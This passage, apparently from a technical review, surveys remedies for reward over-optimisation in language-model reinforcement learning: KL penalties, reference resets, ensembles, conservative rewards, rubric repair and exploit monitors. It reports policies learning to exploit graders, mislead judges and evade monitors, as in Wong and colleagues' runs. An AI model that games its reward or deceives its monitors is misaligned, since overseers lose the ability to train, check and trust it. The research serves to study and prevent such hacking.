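|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the judge, the penalty prevented near-total failure in the larger policy. The smaller policy's gain was within the variation between runs. With the answer key, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one.

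An answer key stays correct however far the policy moves from its starting point, so the distance itself does no harm and penalising it mostly slows learning. A learned grader tends to become less accurate as the policy's outputs become less like the grader's training data, so distance is a rough measure of the risk that the reward is wrong. The value of a penalty therefore depends on whether the reward measures correctness, which computing it with a program does not ensure. In the legal study, a program computed the rewards but counted only surface features.

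Ackermann and colleagues also trained policies against learned reward models on general instructions, and searched for the best strength of each method. The 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons without a penalty and 52.8% with one. They used early stopping in both cases, so the penalty did more than end training sooner, unlike in Gao and colleagues' runs. However, GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results, so the win rates may reflect that judge's weaknesses. The studies' results may differ because of tuning, the algorithm or the graders, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

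*Gradient regularisation*, the last row of the table, limits something other than distance. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient:

$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change to the response would lose it. A large gradient is a sign of this steepness, so penalising it steers training towards flatter regions. In their judge run without regularisation, the gradient grew as exploitation began. Computing the penalty lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

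Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and neither assumption holds for text generation. They also acknowledge that a proxy reward may be inaccurate in regions where it is flat. Flattery that earns a high reward in many different wordings could be one such region, and this method might then favour the exploit.

### Resetting the reference policy

A fixed reference policy restrains a policy for the whole run, even after it has become much better than its starting point. Some developers therefore replace the reference with the current policy from time to time, as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps. If each round reaches its optimum, the rewards add up in the exponent. After $i$ rounds the policy is

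$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a single round with weight $\beta/i$. In the toy model of a judge that overrated one response in a thousand, a weight of 1 kept bad responses at 0.3%. Ten rounds at that weight would be equivalent to a weight of 0.1, which lets them reach 96%. Resets turn a limit on total distance into a limit on speed.

The benefits that Ackermann and colleagues measured are therefore surprising. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold reward model for the final evaluation. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and also helped in two of the other three settings. In the fourth, the rate fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. No fixed penalty weight matched the resets for the 1-billion-parameter model, so a looser penalty can't be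 the whole explanation. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the long rounds. Once the reward levelled off within a round, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses, so the next round began in a safer region.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses resets in training with rewards that programs can check. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following, in eight consecutive runs. They included a K3 KL penalty in the loss with a weight of only 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stalled, they reset the reference policy and the optimiser's state. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, but training continued to improve after a reset.

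They also report that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, which is surprising given its small weight. The K3 formula may explain this. If a token has a probability of 50% under the reference and 0.001% under the policy, $u_t$ is 50,000, and the penalty for that token is about 5 even after multiplying by 0.0001. A reset removes such extreme ratios.

It is hard to say how much resetting the reference model contributed, because the researchers cleared the optimiser state at the same time. Between runs, they also added data, penalised unfinished responses and changed the number of rollouts. In a separate comparison, a KL penalty slowed the loss of entropy, but so did raising the upper clipping limit.

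### Long runs without a KL term

*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) started from the same model as NVIDIA but dropped the KL term. It also used no entropy bonus or resets, and it kept all settings fixed during the run, including a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28. A simple program assigned the reward by checking the final answer.

The run lasted 4,380 steps without collapse. Entropy stayed between about 1.0 and 1.6 late in training, and responses shortened from roughly 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 without a length penalty. Average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. The second version of ProRL, NVIDIA's long-training recipe with reference resets, reached 53.1% after 3,450 steps and about twice as many generated tokens. He, Qu and colleagues also trained a second model with the same settings for 3,440 steps without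 collapse.

NVIDIA's researchers had argued that a KL term is still useful when a run starts from a model that already reasons well. JustRL is a direct counterexample, at least for stability in mathematics, but the two recipes can't be compared fairly because NVIDIA's training also covered other subjects. Mathematics scores don't measure what a model has forgotten elsewhere, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* warns that nothing in an objective without a KL term ties the policy to its original abilities.

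Other runs can need a penalty on policy change even when their reward has no flaw to exploit, because the penalty also guards against bad updates. To save time, large systems often train on rollouts from a policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues found that such training could become unstable without a KL term, and that adding one with a weight of 0.005 stabilised it, either as K1 in the reward or as K3 in the loss. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises distance from the policy that generated the rollouts instead of from a fixed starting point. In its small from-scratch experiments, where the only reward came at the end of a task, GRPO's error grew during training without this term.

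### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so adopting an extremely rare response costs only a little more than adopting a rare one. The *chi-squared divergence* uses the factor itself. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe a general family of penalties that average some convex function of this factor over the reference policy's responses. Squaring the factor's distance from 1 gives

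$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose there are only two possible responses, and training raises the rarer one to 50%:

| Rarer response under the reference policy | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 2.8 | 249 |
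| 0.0001% | 6.2 | 250,000 |

Making the response ten times rarer adds about 1.15 nats to the KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by about ten.

Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed chi-squared penalties for preference training in 2024, and Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed them for proxies that correlate with the true reward. The mathematical appeal is a simple guarantee. If the proxy's error has standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across the reference policy's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

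$$\text{gain in true reward} \ \ge\ \text{gain in proxy reward} - \sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

This holds for any error with a finite variance, including many of the heavy-tailed errors for which a KL limit gives no protection.

The choice of penalty also changes which policy is best. Under a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward, whereas under a chi-squared penalty it grows only linearly. In a hypothetical example, the reference policy produces mediocre answers 69.9% of the time, good ones 30% and answers that exploit the proxy 0.1%. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The best KL weight, about 0.35, gives an average true reward of 0.79, because 11% of answers are still mediocre and 5% are exploits. A chi-squared weight of 0.15 gives 0.99, with 99.3% good answers and 0.7% exploits. The chi-squared penalty's advantage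 depends on exploits being rare under the reference policy.

Long responses make the method much harder to use. The factor for a whole response is a product over all its tokens, so many harmless changes of wording can make it enormous. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats has a chi-squared divergence of at least $e^{10} - 1$, or about 22,000. The guarantee then allows a loss of 148 standard deviations of error, which is too large to be useful. A few extreme rollouts would also dominate any estimate from samples. A practical version would have to work with smaller distances or penalise something more manageable than the full response.

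### Stopping on a held-out score

If a KL penalty only stops the policy earlier on the same curve, a developer can get the same result by saving checkpoints and keeping the best one. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning suggests that the timing need not be exact. A policy that has moved $k$ times as far as the peak keeps a fraction $k(1-\log k)$ of the peak gain:

| Distance relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain kept |
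|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 98% |
| 1.2 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |

Distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so checking every 200 steps would lose very little in a run that peaks at step 1,000. The same interval would be riskier if an exploit appeared abruptly.

The validation score has to be precise enough to show the peak. Accuracy on 84 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 2,500 questions. The validation questions also have to be separate from those used for the final reported scores. NVIDIA's validation set included parts of its evaluation benchmarks, so using it to decide when to reset may have made the final results slightly better than they would be on new problems.

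A larger sample doesn't help if the policy's responses can mislead the scorer. This rule would have selected the Llama policy whose responses misled Liu and colleagues' gold judge, so someone still has to read responses from the chosen checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap doesn't require a stronger judge, but it can't detect a bad rubric either.

Stopping the whole run also ends learning on tasks whose rewards are still reliable. A developer who trains on a mixture of tasks can instead limit just the doubtful reward, as DeepSeek-AI did when it used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage.

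## Trials of ensembles, conservative objectives and other changes to the reward

Limits on policy change restrict how far training can optimise a flawed reward, but they do not change the reward. Developers can also change the reward, by discounting scores that are probably wrong or by correcting the grader that produces them.

### Combining several reward models

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that score the same response. The models usually start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons, but with different random seeds. They tend to agree on text similar to their training data, because the comparisons determine the score there. The seeds affect the score more when the text is unlike the training data, so disagreement is a sign that the score may be wrong.

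Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ into one reward:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{uncertainty}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

Suppose three reward models score a good answer, A, and an exploit, B, that misleads only the third model:

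| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted ($\lambda = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The mean favours the exploit. The worst-case rule favours A, and so does uncertainty weighting for any $\lambda$ above about 0.09.

The members' scores have to be on a common scale. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so one member might score everything 3 points lower than the others. A worst-case ensemble, which takes the minimum score, would then use that member's score for nearly every response. The variance penalty also depends on the scale, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

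Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Most of their ensembles had five members with 44 million parameters each. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among human raters.

The best-of-$n$ experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rewards showed no over-optimisation, while the mean reward avoided it only with clean labels. Final gold scores were up to 30% higher than with a single proxy when labels were clean, and up to 75% higher when they were noisy. These figures compare the methods at the largest $n$, where over-optimisation has already lowered the single proxies' scores, so the advantage over a single proxy stopped at its peak would be smaller. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but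 ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less compute, in which one reward model has three separate output layers. Its gold scores were similar to those of a full ensemble of three in a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. It needed one pass through the training data, while each member of the full ensemble needed three.

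In 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models fine-tuned from the same starting point. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. In a summarisation test, a policy trained with it won 79% of comparisons against a policy trained with one unaveraged reward model. But the averaged model gives only one score per response, so training cannot penalise disagreement between the original models.

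### Errors that all members share

Now suppose all three reward models overrate an exploit, C, with scores of 4.9, 4.8 and 5.0. Its mean score is 4.9, its minimum is 4.8, and the penalty for disagreement is only 0.003, so every rule ranks C far above the good answer.

In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models did not eliminate exploitation, because the members often made the same mistakes. For example, every member can learn to favour longer responses. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than single models.

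Language-model judges can also share weaknesses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained policies using a judge to detect exploits. In the runs they examined, that judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the policy learned to mislead it. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by between 30% and 34%. Adding them to the original judge would therefore have given limited protection, though Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might not share the weakness.

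### Lower confidence bounds

Uncertainty weighting is an example of a *conservative objective*, which lowers the reward where the estimate is uncertain. The textbook version is a lower confidence bound:

$$r_{\text{LCB}}(y) = \hat r(y) - c\,s(y)$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ is the estimated reward, $s(y)$ is its standard error, and $c$ sets the degree of caution. Coste and colleagues subtract the variance instead of the standard error.

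A conservative objective helps because maximising an estimated reward favours answers whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose a familiar answer has a true reward of 2, which the reward model estimates correctly with a standard error of 0.1, and 1,000 unusual answers each have a true reward of 1 and an estimate with a standard error of 1. The highest of those 1,000 estimates will be about 4.2 on average, so a policy that maximises $\hat r$ chooses one of the worse answers. Subtracting $c = 3$ standard errors gives a lower bound of 1.2 for that answer and 1.7 for the familiar one, so a policy that maximises the bound chooses the familiar answer.

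A general guarantee follows if the estimate for every response is within $c\,s(y)$ of its true reward $v(y)$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average bound and $\pi$ any other policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[v] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r_{\text{LCB}}] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{LCB}}] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v] - 2c\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s]$$

The first step holds because the bound never exceeds the true reward, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises the bound. In the last step, the estimate may be too low by $c\,s$, and the bound subtracts another $c\,s$. The conservative policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. A policy that maximises $\hat r$ has a weaker guarantee, because its possible loss also grows with the uncertainty about the responses it chooses.

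The conservative policy can miss real improvements. If one of the unusual answers really had a reward of 4, and the reward model estimated that correctly, the answer's bound would still be only 1, so the policy would reject it along with the 999 worse ones. Labelling more answers of that kind would reduce $s$ and let the policy adopt the good one.

The guarantee also fails when $s$ is too small, as it is for exploit C. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research that estimates $s$ without an ensemble, using a reward model's internal representation of the response.

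In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs of 3,000 steps, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rewards reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

With noisy labels, the variance across ensemble members rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximised their mean, but by only about 20% with uncertainty weighting. This suggests that the penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed, as intended. The test did not include large policies or policies that can deceive a judge.

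### Bounded rewards and information bottlenecks

A cap on the reward limits what an exploit can gain. In 2025, Jiayi Fu and colleagues proposed a smooth version called Preference As Reward, which compares a response's score with that of a reference response:

$$r'(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

This reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. Another point raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.88 for a response that is already 1 point ahead of the reference, but only from 0.993 to 0.998 for one that is 5 points ahead.

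Suppose a group contains three ordinary rollouts, 0, 1 and 2 points ahead of the reference, and an exploit that is 20 points ahead. GRPO's advantages are:

| Lead over the reference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 20 (exploit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage with the raw score | −0.70 | −0.58 | −0.45 | +1.73 |
| Advantage with the bounded score | −1.49 | −0.25 | +0.55 | +1.19 |

The exploit's raw score pushes all the ordinary answers below average. When the score is bounded, training also reinforces the best ordinary answer, though less than the exploit.

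The protection disappears when the ordinary answers tie. If three ordinary answers lead by 5 points and an exploit leads by 20, the exploit's advantage is $\sqrt{3}$ with either score, because normalisation magnifies the tiny remaining difference. A hard cap at 5 would make all four tie, but it would also stop rewarding real improvement beyond that point.

Fu and colleagues reported that their method's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of competing methods. The method still resisted exploitation after two passes through the training data. It is less useful where a judge's scores already lie between 0 and 1.

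InfoRM, which Yuchun Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds an *information bottleneck* to the reward model's training. This makes the model compress each response and penalises it for keeping details that don't help predict people's preferences, which should remove accidental features that a policy could exploit. Miao and colleagues also found that over-optimised responses tended to be outliers in the compressed representation, so outliers could serve as a warning sign. But the bottleneck will keep a misleading feature, such as length, if that feature predicted preferences in the training data.

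### A reward model that reads the policy's internal states

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels during a run should help, but people are slow and expensive. Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, updates the reward model without new labels:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and the software saves the internal states of the policy's last layer.
2. A small added layer summarises those states and blends the summary with the reward model's own representation of the response. The summary's share grows during training.
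3. The reward model scores the responses, and the policy updates.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group become a preference pair. The added layer and the scoring layer train on these pairs, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen.

The researchers tested R2M with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B won on AlpacaEval 2.0, with an adjustment for length:

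| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% |
| Updates to the scoring layer only | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of the policy's states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

The internal states therefore seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

The method's weakness is that it builds the new preference pairs from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model overrates an exploit, the exploit becomes the preferred response in the pair, and the update strengthens the mistake. The rise in accuracy suggests that such mistakes did not dominate here, but the test pairs did not contain responses from a policy optimised against the reward model. The trial also compared finished policies by win rate and did not track a gold score during training.

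R2M has an extra loss term that Huang and colleagues say widens the gaps between scores. This is doubtful, because the formula standardises the scores first, so multiplying every gap by ten leaves the term unchanged. The term mainly encourages one response to stand out from its group.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a grader's errors matter most among the best answers. They assume that true and proxy rewards are both spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The KL-regularised optimal policy then weights a response with proxy reward $u$ by $e^{u/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives 63% of its probability to the top tenth of responses by proxy reward. The model also assumes that proxy reward depends only on true quality, which excludes a grader that prefers the longer of two equally good answers.

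Rubrics are weak in this region because excellent and good answers often meet the same criteria and get the same score. Zhang and colleagues therefore refine each rubric before training. They collect answers to the prompt from strong models, score them with the current rubric and take the top two. A language model then identifies what distinguishes the two answers and uses the difference to write new criteria or sharpen existing ones. In one medical example, the added criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

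Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with GRPO on several versions of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared the policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. The last column shows how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong answers, with ties counted as errors.

| Rubric | Win rate, medicine | Win rate, finance | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
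| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined on one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined on four strong pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined on four strong pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

The pattern mostly supports the theory, but the last two rows do not fit it. Varied answers gave higher win rates despite slightly lower agreement, so accuracy among strong answers can't be the whole explanation.

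In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs kept their gains much longer, but over-optimisation still appeared late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so any bias it has could go undetected in these results. As a partial check, the score on HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics, rose from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

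### Repairing rubrics by attacking them

Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge by training it on examples of empty answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, apply a similar idea to rubrics, using a language model to find the failures. Their system, RubricArmor, works on one prompt at a time before reinforcement learning begins:

1. An attacker model writes a response that is meant to satisfy every criterion while doing the task badly.
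2. The judge grades the response. If it earns full marks, another model checks that it has a serious defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer model finds the valid criteria intact.

The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checked only that the answer named Paris. A response that placed Paris in Asia earned full marks until the repair added a check for that error.

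On nine sets of response pairs, rubrics written directly from the prompt identified the better response with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response. The number of criteria hardly changed, so longer rubrics do not explain the gain.

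Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 user prompts. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | Zhang and colleagues' method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

The differences were small for Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three. Yang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. It consists of gains that persisted after adjustments for length and style, which policies often inflate to exploit a grader. The attacker, a language model, may also miss weaknesses that a policy would find over millions of rollouts. If the model that confirms defects makes a mistake, the repair can add that mistake to the rubric.

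### Revising rubrics during training

Rubric Dropout varies the criteria at random during a run. Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric changes them in response to the policy's mistakes. It also grades differently, because their deletion test had shown that judges often credit content that is missing. The judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

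Coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether the available evidence backs it up. A response that states the wrong sample size therefore has coverage but earns little credit.

The system adds two other safeguards. Each prompt is paired with another that differs in one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, so a generic answer is less likely to satisfy both rubrics. For most tasks, a small separate model also answers factual questions using only the policy's response, and the reward includes its score.

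After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, within limits that preserve their order of importance. A language model proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. The system accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses and leaves the meaning unchanged.

On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, MetaRubric did much better than GRPO with a fixed judge. Other training algorithms closed most of that gap without it:

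| Policy | GRPO, fixed judge | Best of three other algorithms | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

Fan and Yoon ran each setting once, so leads of one or two points over the best alternative may be chance.

The finished rubrics helped little by themselves. When Fan and Yoon trained a new Qwen3-4B policy on them, its accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard rose only from 8.8 to 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubrics. They conclude that the sequence of revisions matters because each revision suits the policy's errors at that stage. They compared finished policies, so the experiment doesn't show whether their panel's scores would still fall late in a long run.

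### Program checks and hidden answers

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RLR³, a method for questions about images that leaves fewer decisions to a judge. When a criterion concerns a specific value, such as a time or a position, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The judge grades only the remaining criteria. If the response fails an essential criterion, the whole reward is zero, so meeting minor criteria can't make up for it.

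RLR³ also withholds information from its graders. The model that extracts values never receives the correct value, because it might copy that instead of the policy's answer. None of the graders receive the image, because they might solve the problem themselves and credit the response with their own solution. Zhao and colleagues suspected the same fault in large judges.

Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses. The table shows false-positive rates for three of the four types:

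| Grader | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Graders see the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Extractor sees the correct value | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Each type had only 250 responses, so the individual differences are uncertain, but they are all in the same direction. All four graders scored between 94.6% and 95.3% on ordinary responses, so a normal accuracy test would not have shown the differences. RLR³ still accepted nearly a fifth of the deliberate attacks.

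Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B for 1,000 steps on each of three datasets. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than when the reward only checked the final answer. On many benchmarks, performance also held up for longer during the run. Performance still fluctuated noticeably between checkpoints. Some of the improvement probably comes from more detailed feedback rather than resistance to exploits, since a final-answer check is already hard to exploit. They also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks, which slightly inflates both sets of scores.

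### Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts

A developer can also keep the main grader unchanged and add a *monitor*, a separate classifier or judge that checks rollouts for exploits. The training software then either penalises flagged rollouts or leaves them out of the update.

Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1 if it goes unnoticed and −1 if the monitor flags it, while an honest attempt earns 1 if it succeeds, which happens 30% of the time, and 0 otherwise. If the monitor catches a share $d$ of exploits, an exploit earns $1 - 2d$ on average, which is more than an honest attempt earns when the monitor catches fewer than 35% of exploits. Discarding flagged rollouts instead of penalising them never makes exploits less rewarding than honest attempts, because any that the monitor misses still earn full reward. Training therefore continues to reinforce them, only more slowly.

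*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that its best methods matched the performance of policies trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase exploitation. But it also reports that monitors are imperfect and that results vary between runs.

Wong and colleagues studied that variation by running each setting with ten random seeds. With straightforward monitors, most runs still learned the exploit. The policies were also less capable than those trained without a loophole, and many had learned to mislead the monitor.

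A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Simulated monitors with random errors did better than real ones of similar accuracy, because a policy can't learn to exploit mistakes that have no pattern. Heavier penalties suppressed exploits more effectively, but they also increased the pressure on the policy to evade the monitor, and some runs degenerated into wrong answers. Discarding rollouts created less of this pressure but let some exploits spread.

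More capable judges and easier training problems reduced exploitation. In some settings, combining such changes brought it back down to its level before training, with little loss of performance. Wong and colleagues stress that no method fully prevented exploits without some drawback. They tested one 4-billion-parameter model, with loopholes they already knew how to recognise.

### Cost, evidence and length of run

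| Remedy | Added cost | Main evidence | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles with conservative rewards | several reward models to train and run | gold scores throughout training | 3,000 PPO steps, or 6,000 with the largest proxies |
| Bounded reward | almost none | win rates | two passes through the data |
| R2M | small updates at every step | win rates of finished policies | about 51,000 dialogue responses or a million short summaries |
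| Rubrics refined on strong answers | strong-model answers and revisions for each prompt | win rates throughout training | long enough for the decline to return |
| RubricArmor | up to seven rounds of model calls for each prompt | win rates of finished policies | 2,000 prompts |
| MetaRubric | extra grading and revisions throughout training | benchmark scores of finished policies | one run per setting |
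| RLR³ | correct values, checking programs and a trained grader | benchmark scores throughout training | 1,000 steps |
| Monitors | a check on every rollout | exploit rates over ten seeds | mostly 200 to 400 steps |

Ensembles have the most direct evidence, because Coste and colleagues showed that the gold score stopped falling with an ensemble. But their policy and proxies were small by current standards, and errors shared by an ensemble's members remain the main weakness. Refining or repairing rubrics is attractive for long runs because it adds no work during training, but only Zhang and colleagues' trial followed quality past its peak. Comparing finished policies can't show whether a remedy prevents a decline or only delays it.

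The trials also gave policies few chances to find rare exploits. Wong and colleagues' 400-step runs each produced about 102,000 rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. If the starting policy produces an exploit once in a million responses and that rate does not change, the exploit has about a 10% chance of appearing in a 400-step run and a 99.5% chance in a run as long as R1-Zero's.
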